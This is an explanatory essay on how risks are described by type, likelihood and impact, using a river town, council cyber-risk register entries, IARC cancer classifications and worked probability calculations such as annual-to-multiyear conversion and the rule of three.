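# Describing a risk by type, likelihood and impact, and why the three are confused

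## The three questions a description of a risk answers

A risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Engineers, insurers, doctors and regulators describe risks to compare them and decide which ones deserve money or attention. A full description covers three attributes. The type is the kind of event or harm that could happen. The likelihood is how probable the event is within a stated period and under stated conditions. The impact, or severity, is how bad the consequences are if the event happens. People often state only one of the three and leave the listener to guess which.

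People can mean different things by the sentence "flooding is a high risk for this town". A council member may mean that flooding ranks near the top of the things that could go wrong there, well above earthquakes. An engineer may mean that a flood is probable. A resident who lives beside the water may mean that a flood, however rare, would ruin her. All three can agree with the sentence and still disagree about what the town should do, because frequent, shallow floods require pumps and raised wiring, while rare, deep floods require a way to get people out.

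### The set of triplets

The standard way to pull these meanings apart comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Both men worked as consultants, much of the time on nuclear power, and they wanted a definition that would hold up in public disputes and in court. Someone who analyses a risk, they argue, is answering three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
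3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

One set of answers makes a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*. More than one thing can usually go wrong, so the analyst writes a list, one triplet to a line, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997), a talk to fellow risk analysts, fills in one line as an illustration. The scenario is a fire or explosion. The likelihood is 0.01%, which can't be used without a period, such as a year. The consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, some environmental problems and a damaged reputation. The definition allows this mix because *x* can be a list of several kinds of damage, with no common unit.

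Each scenario is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage, and the analyst has to draw the categories so that they do not overlap, or the same event will appear on two lines. The list also has to be complete, which is harder. Critics of an early study of reactor accidents had objected that the possible scenarios are endless, so any finite list leaves some out, perhaps the worst ones. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding one more line, "other", for everything nobody has thought of, and by estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in that category has happened so far. This is useful because it turns a vague worry into a quantity that people can argue about. But while the analyst can learn something from a clean record about how often unforeseen accidents occur, it is very little help in estimating how bad one would be, so the damage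 *x* on that last line stays close to a guess.

### Why one number is too small

Many people shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick call that misleading and prefer "probability *and* consequence", because multiplying the two can give a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe the same score, though hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. For example, making an event ten times less probable and ten times more damaging leaves the product unchanged.

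When there are many scenarios, adding up the product of likelihood and impact for each one gives the expected loss, which is the average loss over all the possibilities. This sum has the same problem as a single product, but the problem is harder to notice. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter in the Dutch university's engineering textbook, points out that one total cannot show whether it comes from many small losses or a few enormous ones.

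Kaplan and Garrick treat a risk as a curve that shows the chance of a loss of at least a given size. To build it, they sort the scenarios from least to most damaging and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of the scenario at that level and every worse one. Plotted against the size of the loss, these totals form a descending staircase, which becomes smooth as the categories get finer. The expected loss is the mean of the distribution the curve describes, so they regard it as one fact about the risk.

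Kaplan and Garrick accept that when two risk curves cross, there is no general answer to which risk is greater. This can happen when one design for a plant is more prone to small accidents and another to large ones. An analyst can force an answer by putting a value on each size of loss and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this discards a great deal of information. It also relies on a judgement about how much worse large losses are than small ones, and readers can't see that judgement in the single number that results.

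A single curve is also not enough, because it doesn't show how sure the analysts are of it. The fuller version of the definition therefore replaces each single probability with a range of possible frequencies, weighted by how plausible each is on the evidence, so that one curve becomes a family of curves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the same scheme. *Risk*, an entry in the NRC's glossary, defines a risk as the combined answer to the three questions. *Level 3 PRA Project*, an NRC page on its reactor studies, adds a fourth question about how confident the analysts are in the other three answers.

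### Rival definitions

Not everyone accepts the triplets, and the disagreement is old. Kaplan recalls that one of the first acts of the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, was to set up a committee to define "risk". The committee gave up after four years and recommended that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), written by a later committee of the same society, lists seven acceptable definitions in words and, separately, ways to measure or describe a risk.

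Expected loss is the most widespread rival definition of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear accidents, and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines today. Some analysts accept no other. Kaplan and Garrick took their best-known examples of risk curves from the same study. Expected loss is attractive because a single number lets an official rank many risks quickly. Aven and colleagues accept that expected consequences can be informative for large populations. An insurer with policies on thousands of scattered houses will see losses close to the average in most years, but a single town will not, because its levee either holds or fails in any given year. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), an introduction by the Stanford engineer Paté-Cornell, calls expected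 value a simple but insufficient definition because a cautious decision maker gives more weight to the extremes than the average does.

Others use "risk" for probability alone. Paté-Cornell notes that it can mean the chance that a system or procedure fails in a given time. This is adequate when the consequence is always the same, as when a surgeon quotes the risk of dying under anaesthetic. When outcomes vary in severity, probability alone leaves out how bad they could be.

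A broader family of definitions starts from uncertainty about outcomes. The international standards body ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and economists often mean by it how far a return may stray from what they expect. The better definitions in this family also include severity, because uncertainty alone is not enough. Kaplan and Garrick imagine an heir waiting to learn whether he will receive one million dollars or two. He is uncertain, but nobody would say he faces a risk. Conversely, the number of people who die on a large country's roads changes little from year to year, so there is little uncertainty about the total, yet thousands die. One of the seven definitions that Aven and colleagues list describes risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something that people value.

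Aven and colleagues also class the set of triplets as a measurement, like expected loss, and insist that no measurement is the risk itself. A driver on an icy road faces a risk whether or not anyone has written down a probability. That seems right as a matter of language, and it counts against Kaplan and Garrick's claim that the list *is* the risk. It is a much weaker objection to using the list to describe a risk. Aven and colleagues give the list as one example of a description, and add that whether any such description is suitable depends on the situation. Another of their examples combines stated consequences, a measure of uncertainty and the knowledge both are based on, and that last part is close to what the NRC wants from its fourth question.

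Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. An amending regulation of July 2026 changed other parts of the article but not this definition, which is still in force. The definition covers likelihood and impact explicitly, as probability and severity, but includes type only through the general word "harm". The Act doesn't specify how to combine probability and severity, so a company could multiply them, place them on a grid or report them side by side.

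### One word, several meanings

A careful definition helps only if people keep to it, and with "risk" they mostly do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several established meanings and illustrates some of them with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face: here the word stands for the unwanted event. Smoking is a health risk: now it stands for the cause. The risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%: that is a probability. Then there is the expected size of the harm, such as the average number of deaths to expect from a possible accident. (Decision theorists have a further use, in which a choice "under risk" is one where the probabilities are known.)

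That list doesn't include impact by itself, although people use the word "risk" for it. TU Delft reprints a collection of eleven definitions from the social sciences, one of which is the seriousness of the worst possible consequence. Each meaning of "risk" can be used in a natural sentence about the same town.

| What "risk" stands for | In a sentence about the town | What the sentence is about |
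|---|---|---|
| The unwanted event | "Flooding is one of the risks here." | Type |
| The cause of the event | "The river is a risk to the town." | Hazard |
| The probability | "The risk is higher in a wet winter." | Likelihood |
| The seriousness of the worst case | "With a school by the water, the risk is huge." | Impact |
| The expected size of the harm | "The risk comes to so much damage a year." | Likelihood and impact together |

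This ambiguity is the first source of the confusion between type, likelihood and impact. Speakers and listeners can shift from one row of the table to another while the word "risk" stays the same. The NRC gives the example of a large meteor striking a house, where the consequences would be devastating but the risk is low because the probability is so small. This makes sense if "risk" combines likelihood and impact, but it sounds contradictory to someone who takes "risk" to mean "how bad it would be".

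Official texts also use "risk" inconsistently. In its 2021 lexicon, the British product safety office, OPSS, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm, but the note under that definition describes risk as "an event that can have negative impact". The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, then later in the same list of definitions describes a "systemic risk" as a risk with a significant impact on the Union market. An event can have an impact on a market, but it is hard to see how a combination of a probability and a severity could.

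Tighter definitions will probably not end this confusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguistic evidence indicates that the technical definitions of "risk" have had virtually no effect on how people use the word outside technical work. The practical remedy is to write "likelihood" or "impact" when that is what one means, and to keep "risk" for the full description of type, likelihood and impact.

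A hazard is something that can cause harm, however likely that harm is, while a description of a risk includes the likelihood. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard to a rowboat and an ocean liner, but the risk of crossing it is great in the rowboat and small in the liner.

### A town on a river

Suppose the town in the opening sentence is small and lies on the bank of a slow river. The old quarter, which has shops, a school and some of the cheapest housing, is on flat ground behind an earth levee. The newer streets are on a hill and do not flood. A gauge at the bridge measures the water level, and the local newspaper runs a story whenever it rises.

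The river is the hazard, and it is there every day. Asking what can happen adds several risks to the list. The water may rise over the top of the levee. The levee may give way at a weak spot while the river is still well below the top, flooding the old quarter with much less warning. Or a cloudburst may flood the streets behind the levee while the river stays low. Residents would call all of these "the flood risk", but each has its own likelihood, which the gauge can help estimate in some cases more than others. Each also has its own impact, which depends on things unrelated to the river, such as whether the water comes at night and whether anyone has told the school.

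## Stating the type: what exactly could happen

In the river town, "the flood risk" covered at least three events, and nobody can estimate a probability until someone says which one they mean. Many labels are even vaguer. For example, organisations often list "cyber risk" in their risk register, the list of risks that managers keep and review. "Cyber risk" is a subject, like "weather", so nobody could check whether it had happened.

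### From a label to an event

Goyal, Scott and Tucker (2025), in *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios*, a guide for security analysts, complain that most entries in such registers are labels of this sort. Many describe a weakness, such as poor passwords, but omit its consequences. The guide recommends writing a sentence that names a threat, the asset it harms, the method and the effect. "We might get hit by ransomware" (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) becomes "A criminal gang encrypts the billing system, stops the service and demands a ransom."

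That is much better, but two people could still argue afterwards about whether it had happened. Goyal and colleagues define a scenario as time-bound, yet their example sentences give no time period and don't say how long a stoppage has to last.

Forecasters have stricter rules because they have to score predictions against events. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a public forecasting site, ask question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source for the answer, settle borderline cases in advance and plan for the source disappearing. The guidelines also include a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who read it could say definitely whether the event happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because countries now rarely declare war and may call the fighting a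 "special military operation".

Suppose the river town's council has "cyber risk" on its register. An official could rewrite the entry in five steps:

1. Say what would suffer the harm. The official picks the payment system, which collects water bills and pays staff. The entry now reads "an attack on the payment system".
2. Say what counts as the event. Automated programs probe almost any machine on the internet, so "an attack" would come true every year. The official writes "an outsider encrypts files on the payment system, and the council cannot take or make payments for at least 24 hours in a row". (The 24 hours is a severity level inside the definition.)
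3. Say where. An attack on the council's bank could also stop payments. The official limits the event to machines that the council runs itself.
4. Set the period, here 1 January to 31 December 2027.
5. Name the evidence. The IT department's incident log would settle the matter, except that ransomware might encrypt the log too. The official therefore adds a fallback, the outside auditor's annual report.

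The finished entry is long:

> In 2027, an outsider encrypts files on payment machines that the council runs itself, and the council cannot take or make payments for at least 24 hours in a row, as recorded in its incident log or, if no log survives, in the auditor's annual report.

A clairvoyant could answer that, but the right wording also depends on the decision the estimate will serve. Suppose staff spot an intruder and switch the machines off before he encrypts anything, and payments stop for two days. Under this wording, the event did not happen. If the council wants to know how often it will need another way to pay its staff, those two days should count, and the official should define the event by the stoppage alone.

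The entry is also narrower than the original worry, because it doesn't cover thieves who copy residents' bank details and leave the machines running. Metaculus recommends breaking a broad worry into several specific questions. For "Will the US decline as a world power?", it suggests asking about the country's place in the GDP rankings, the dollar's status as the leading reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Anyone can check the answers, but people who know all three could still disagree about whether the US has declined.

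Definitions can go wrong by being vague or by being precise about the wrong thing. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that needed an arbiter because the parties disagreed about what it means to "regularly sell" something and what counts as a "restaurant". It also describes a question with the second problem, which asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which the Department never gave, so the question resolved as "no" and a forecaster who had correctly expected a launch would have scored badly.

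Vagueness is still the worse fault, because it prevents anyone from learning how good the estimates are. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues note in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts* that research on forecasting is effectively limited to forecasts of clearly defined events.

### Sorting by cause and by effect

An analyst with more than a handful of events in a register needs to sort them, either by cause or by the harm they do. In the river town, a high river and a cloudburst can both flood the old quarter. An engineer deciding whether to raise the levee needs the events sorted by cause, since a higher levee won't prevent flooding from a cloudburst, while the head of the school needs them sorted by harm.

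Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, sort the risks of artificial intelligence both ways. They found 74 documents that propose a general classification of AI risks and copied every category and subcategory of risk into one database, which has 1,725 entries. Many entries overlap because the documents describe many of the same risks, so the number of separate risks is far smaller.

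The causal taxonomy classifies each entry by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action. Intent is whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after the developer deploys the system (puts it into use). Each factor also has an "other" level for unclear or mixed entries. The domain taxonomy groups entries by the kind of hazard or harm, in seven domains such as misinformation and "privacy & security", which divide into 24 subdomains.

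Sorting both ways exposes a problem with names. Slattery and colleagues borrow a term from psychology, "jingle jangle fallacies", for using one name for different risks or different names for the same risk. Their example is "privacy", which can mean that a model leaks sensitive information from its training data or that a government watches its citizens. Two invented events show how far apart those are:

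| | A chatbot reveals a patient's address from its training data | A government uses AI to track its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional |
| Timing | After deployment | After deployment |
| Subdomain | Compromise of privacy | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |

If one forecaster gives "a serious privacy failure" a probability of 80% and another gives it 5%, they may have different events in mind rather than disagree. The reverse mistake, counting one risk as two, often comes from sorting some risks by method and others by result. If one department records a theft as "phishing" (messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords) and another records the same theft as "payment fraud", a reader of both registers sees two risks.

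Slattery and colleagues could place only 1,480 of the entries in the causal taxonomy and 1,506 in the domain taxonomy. Some of the rest were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions", and one read only "Governance - Regulation", with no explanation of how regulation was a risk. Like "cyber risk", these descriptions leave unclear what exactly could happen. Among the entries with a causal code, 21% were coded "other" for entity, because the source was ambiguous or attributed the risk to the interaction between people and machines. Slattery and colleagues concede that choosing between human and AI is a simplification.

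The domain taxonomy also mixes harms with things that can lead to them. A leaked address is a harm, but "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is a hazard, and "competitive dynamics" is a pressure on companies that makes several harms more likely. Entries can therefore belong in more than one place, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an AI system that helps a criminal write malicious software fits under both dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. This overlap does little damage in a catalogue and may even help people find things, but anyone who assigns probabilities to the headings and adds them up will count some risks twice.

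### Splitting, merging and double counting

How finely an analyst divides a type changes the numbers on the page even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose the council's official gives the payment stoppage a 10% chance of happening in 2027 and a flood in the old quarter a 4% chance. A consultant then splits the stoppage into five, according to how the first successful attacker of the year got in: a deceptive email, a stolen password, an unrepaired flaw in a server, a contractor's account or an infected software update. Only one of these can be the first, so the five do not overlap. If they are equally likely, then

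$$P(\text{stoppage}) = 2\% + 2\% + 2\% + 2\% + 2\% = 10\%$$

The council is as exposed as before, but on a register ranked by probability the flood has moved from second place to first, because no line about the payment system now exceeds 2%. Someone who wanted the flood at the bottom could split it too, into the high river, the weak levee and the cloudburst. A ranking of types therefore means little unless the types are about equally broad or the register shows each group's total next to its parts.

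The right number of parts depends on the purpose. Goyal and colleagues suggest that "cyber threat actor" is often too imprecise and one named hacking group often too precise, and they choose the level of detail to suit the purpose. A team that wants to compare attackers writes several scenarios that differ only in the threat, while a team more concerned about which systems would be harmed keeps the threat general and varies the asset. By the same reasoning, the council should keep one line if it is deciding whether to buy backup machines, since those help however the attacker got in. It should keep five if it is choosing between staff training and stricter contracts.

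When types overlap, adding them up counts some events twice. Say a register gives "ransomware" a 6% chance for the year and "an attack through a supplier" 5%, and the chance of both is 3%, since gangs sometimes deliver ransomware through a supplier. The two lines add up to 11%, but the chance of at least one of them is lower:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) = 6\% + 5\% - 3\% = 8\%$$

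The two lines overlap because one is sorted by tool and the other by means of entry. Sorting every line by the same feature usually removes the overlap.

A list without overlaps can still add up to too little, because it may leave something out. The consultant's five routes make up the whole 10% only if there is no sixth, and leaving a route off the list has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. This is the reason for Kaplan and Garrick's extra line, "other". Omissions are normal even in careful work. The classifications that Slattery and colleagues collected cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20. A company that took a typical one as its checklist would miss about two thirds of the headings. The 24 are not complete either, since they come from what people had already written down. (The "other" levels in the causal taxonomy do a different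 job, because they hold known risks with unclear causes.)

An "other" line has to be as checkable as the rest, even though nobody knows what belongs in it. The official can define it by its effect, such as "the council cannot take or make payments for at least 24 hours, for any reason not listed above". People can then recognise the event without having foreseen its cause.

### What a type leaves out: the cancer groups

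Even a precise description of the type of harm leaves out how probable and how large the harm is. A familiar example of people inferring the size of a harm from its type involves the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer research body of the World Health Organization (WHO). IARC reviews chemicals, foods, occupations and other exposures and places each in a group.

IARC (2019), in the preamble to its series of reviews, separates cancer hazards from cancer risk, the estimated probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. The groups concern only the hazard. They grade how strong the evidence is that an exposure can cause cancer at all:

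| Group | Label | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence from studies of people |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of a biological mechanism |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Too little evidence to place it elsewhere, which does not mean it is safe |

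The labels are easy to misread because "probably carcinogenic" sounds like a statement that someone exposed will probably get cancer. IARC says that "probably" and "possibly" have no quantitative significance, and that "probably" only indicates stronger evidence than "possibly". The title of IARC's series added to the confusion by referring to carcinogenic "risks" from the 1970s until 2019, when IARC changed the word to "hazards".

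Processed meat, such as ham and sausages, is in Group 1 with tobacco smoking. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a Q&A page on the classification, states that this does not mean the two are equally dangerous. It cites estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about 1 million from tobacco. *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023* attributes 21.4% of all cancer deaths in 2023 to tobacco.

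Death tolls depend partly on how many people smoke or eat ham, so they don't show how dangerous each habit is for one person. WHO cites an analysis of ten studies in which every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raised the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If someone's chance of the disease were 5 in 100, an 18% increase would make it about 6 in 100. More recent work allows a closer comparison with smoking, using a method that deliberately takes the most cautious reading of the evidence. *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages* (Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin, 2025) puts the average increase in colorectal cancer from processed meat at 7% or more. *Health effects associated with smoking* gives 107% for smoking and lung cancer. The habits and cancers differ, but the gap is wide enough for the comparison to hold.

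A food in a lower group may even cause more deaths than one in a higher group. Red meat is in Group 2A because researchers could not rule out other explanations for the link with cancer in studies of people. WHO reports that, if the link is real, diets high in red meat could cause 50,000 cancer deaths a year, which is more than its figure for processed meat.

IARC classifies hazards even where the risk looks low, because exposure may be slight but widespread, and in many populations nobody has measured it. Once health authorities know that something can cause cancer, they know to measure exposure to it, and they need those measurements to estimate the probability of harm.

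## Estimating likelihood

To use a likelihood, readers need to know which event it refers to, over what period, for whom and under what conditions. Suppose the river town's engineer puts the chance of a flood at 2%. She means that the river has a 2% chance each year of rising over the levee as it now stands. A resident could easily think she means that his own house has a 2% chance of ever flooding.

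### Of what, over what period, for whom, given what

The definition of a natural hazard event usually includes a size. The US Geological Survey (USGS) page *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* defines a "100-year flood" as a flow that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. The name leads people to expect these floods at regular intervals. On the Embarras River in Illinois, where the record covers 98 years, "10-year floods" came anywhere from 4 to 28 years apart, although the average gap was about ten years. USGS now encourages people to give the yearly percentage instead.

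The period comes next. To get through 30 years without water over the levee, the town has to get through every single year, so the chance of at least one flood is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.02)^{30} = 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

A council deciding whether to rent pumps this winter needs the 2%, and a family taking out a 30-year mortgage needs the 45%. (Multiplying 2% by 30 gives 60%, which is too high because it counts a future with two floods twice.)

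For Britain's national risk register, departments judge the likelihood of accidents and severe weather over five years but that of malicious acts, such as terrorism, over two, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. An attack with a 5% chance in two years is more likely in a given year (about 2.5%) than an accident with a 10% chance in five years (about 2.1%).

If the event is a death, the analyst also has to decide how long after a disaster to keep counting deaths. *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, by Logan, Aven and colleagues, illustrates this with Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. The paper reports 534 excess deaths one month after the storm and 1,654 after six months, as damaged infrastructure and poor water continued to cause deaths. By the longer count, a resident's chance of dying from such a storm is about three times as high.

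The likelihood can change just as much depending on who is exposed. The engineer's 2% applies to the old quarter, while the figure for the streets on the hill is zero. In medicine, likelihood is often given per operation. If a complication occurs once in 1,000 operations, each patient faces a 0.1% chance, but a hospital that performs 500 a year has a 39% chance of at least one case that year.

The conditions attached to a likelihood estimate are the easiest part to leave out. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked Scottish mountain users how likely someone crossing a steep slope was to set off an avalanche. This probability applies only if someone crosses, so it can be high on a day when few avalanches happen because everyone has stayed at home.

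### Rates and probabilities

An occurrence rate is the average number of events per unit of time or exposure, and it can be greater than one. A probability is the chance that the event happens at least once in a given period, so it can't exceed 100%. If water covers the town's lowest street three times every two years, the rate is 1.5 a year, but the chance of a flood in a given year can't be 150%. Fleurence and Hollenbeak (2007), in *Rates and Probabilities in Economic Modelling*, found that people modelling the cost-effectiveness of medical treatments still confused the two, even though earlier authors had explained the difference.

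To turn a rate *r* into a probability over a time *t*, divide the time into a large number *n* of short slices. The chance of an event in each slice is about *rt/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*rt*). The two conversions are therefore

$$P = 1 - e^{-rt} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = -\frac{\ln(1-P)}{t}$$

For the lowest street, the chance of water at least once in a year is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%.

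| Average events per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |

When events are rare and the period is short, the rate and the probability are almost equal, so people can confuse them for years without noticing. *Costs and consequences of chronic pain due to musculoskeletal disorders*, a Chilean study, converts 5.1 deaths per 1,000 people a year into 0.42 a month, about the same as dividing by 12. Simple division is less accurate for larger probabilities. Dividing the town's 45% chance over 30 years by 30 gives 1.5% a year, a quarter less than the true figure.

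Both formulas work only if the rate stays constant. If the levee is sinking, and the yearly chance of a flood is 2% for ten years and 4% for the next twenty, the engineer has to multiply together each year's chance of no flood and subtract the product from 1. The chance of at least one flood in the thirty years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.96²⁰, or 64%. The formulas also require that one flood doesn't make another more or less likely. If wet years come in runs, floods cluster, and for the same average rate the town is more likely to have no floods and also more likely to have several.

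### From the start of an event to the harm

Many accidents begin with something that usually does no harm. Engineers call it an initiating event. Paté-Cornell gives the example of a broken pipe in a nuclear plant, after which the analyst works out what state the plant could end up in and what would follow. The probability of the whole sequence comes from a basic rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

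Suppose the river reaches a danger mark on the levee in 20% of years, and in a year when it does, the levee has a 5% chance of giving way at its weak spot. The chance of a breach in any one year is

$$20\% \times 5\% = 1\%$$

If the council's leaflet gives only the 20%, residents will worry too much, because the river usually falls again without doing damage. If it gives only the 5%, some may overlook the condition and take 5% as the yearly chance of a breach, which is five times too high. Others may relax because the levee holds 95 times out of 100, without asking how often the water gets that high.

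The sequence can include more steps. If a breach has a 30% chance of killing someone, the yearly chance of a death from a breach is 0.3%. A warning siren would reduce only the 30%, while repairing the weak spot would reduce the 5%. The council can't tell from the 0.3% alone which figure each measure would reduce.

The second probability must be the probability of the second event *given* the first. If the siren is out of order 2% of the time, multiplying that by the 1% chance of a breach gives a 0.02% chance each year of a breach without a warning. But the storm that raises the river may also cut the power, and if the siren fails in 40% of such storms, the yearly chance is 0.4%, twenty times higher. Paté-Cornell warns that outside events such as floods and earthquakes can hit every part of a system at once, including the backups.

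The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives similar advice. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) suggests judging a cause and its effect separately, particularly when the cause is doubtful but would almost certainly have a grave effect if it occurred.

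### Starting from a base rate

The usual starting point for any of these numbers is a base rate, which is how often events of the same type have happened in a comparable group of past cases. The council official who gave the payment stoppage a 10% chance in 2027 could have found it as follows. (The counts are invented.)

The official first chooses a comparison group, small councils that run their own payment machines. There are 240 of them with five years of records, which makes 1,200 council-years of exposure. They had 96 stoppages that fit the wording on the register. The rate is 96 / 1,200 = 0.08 a year, so the chance that a council has at least one stoppage in a year is about 7.7%. The count could come from incident reports if councils report nearly all their stoppages. The official also needs the exposure, because 96 stoppages in 12,000 council-years would be a tenth of the rate.

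The official then adjusts the estimate because this council runs old server software. Councils with old software make up 400 of the council-years and had 42 of the stoppages, a rate of 0.105 a year, or a 10% chance. This council also has a very small IT team, but raising the figure again for that would partly repeat the first adjustment, because a small team is often the reason the software is old.

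Suppose the official narrows the group further, to twelve councils that share this one's supplier. They have had three stoppages in 60 council-years, a rate of 5% a year. They resemble the council more closely, but a single extra stoppage would have raised their rate by a third. No formula determines the right group, so it is sensible to try several defensible ones and see how much the estimate changes. Here it ranges from 5% to 10%, and the official should report that range.

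Hydrologists similarly estimate the likelihood of a flood from the highest flow recorded at a gauge each year. The comparison group is the river's own past, which is a less reliable guide if the river has changed. USGS lists new reservoirs, more paved ground and shifts in climate among the reasons the size of a 100-year flood may change.

### When there are no past cases

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Paté-Cornell writes that the crew of the BP oil well that blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 had ignored several near misses, hoping that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch.

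*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule from the statistician Hanley to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. A surgeon who has severed no bile ducts in 100 operations can't rule out a rate of 3%.

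The rule of three comes from asking how high the true probability *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The result is a ceiling, and a surgeon who quoted 3% as the best estimate would usually be far too gloomy.

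The trials also have to be real tests. If the town's levee has stood for 60 years without a breach, the rule gives a ceiling of 5% a year. But if the water reached the danger mark in only 12 of those years, the other 48 show almost nothing about whether the weak spot would hold. The rule is too rough for 12 trials, and the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/12), gives a ceiling of 22% for each high-water year. The engineer's 5% is well below that, so it must be based on something besides the record, such as soil tests.

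Paté-Cornell recommends filling such gaps with tests, models and data on similar parts used elsewhere. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, for example, could draw on the US Navy's experience with submarine reactors. Breaking an unprecedented event into steps often helps, because some of the steps will have happened before.

When data are insufficient, analysts ask experts, and how they ask affects the answer. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to earlier figures. They suggest having each expert write down an estimate before any discussion. Paté-Cornell suggests consulting several experts and asking each only about the parts they know from experience. If they disagree, the analyst can weight their answers by credibility or, sometimes more effectively, bring them together to compare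 their evidence.

In the Chilean study, for example, researchers found no published figures for how patients with chronic pain move between states of health, so they asked 13 clinicians six questions. The clinicians spread their answers over a grid, which recorded both their best guesses and how unsure they were, and the researchers combined the results. The combined answers are more informative than 13 single numbers, but combining them can't correct a mistake that all 13 clinicians share.

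Expert estimates are hardest to check for events that nobody has seen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that expert judgment may be necessary for rare, severe risks from the most capable AI systems, but that researchers have hardly explored its limits there. The paper describes one approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks, in which analysts split an attack into steps, estimate each step for attackers without AI, and then use AI models' test results as a rough guide to how much AI changes each estimate. The initial estimates can be based on past attacks, but the adjustment for AI is much less certain because it is hard to infer real harm from a model's test results.

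### How people read "likely"

Many organisations express likelihood with a word instead of a number. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) argues that a figure such as 55% would look too precise, because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. To keep the wording consistent, analysts use an official scale that assigns each word a range of percentages.

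Readers who don't have the scale often have other numbers in mind. Kucharski asked people to put a percentage on 19 phrases in an online quiz, which he describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Thimons (2026) analysed the answers of 5,174 of them in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column below leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

| Phrase | Official UK range | Median answer in the quiz | Middle 80% of answers |
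|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | About 55–75% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | 95% | 90–99% |

"Realistic possibility" had the worst results. Its median answer was outside the official range, and the answers were about twice as spread out as those for "likely". The quiz takers were volunteers, and Thimons points out that they were mostly native English speakers and highly educated. The general public might well disagree more about what these terms mean.

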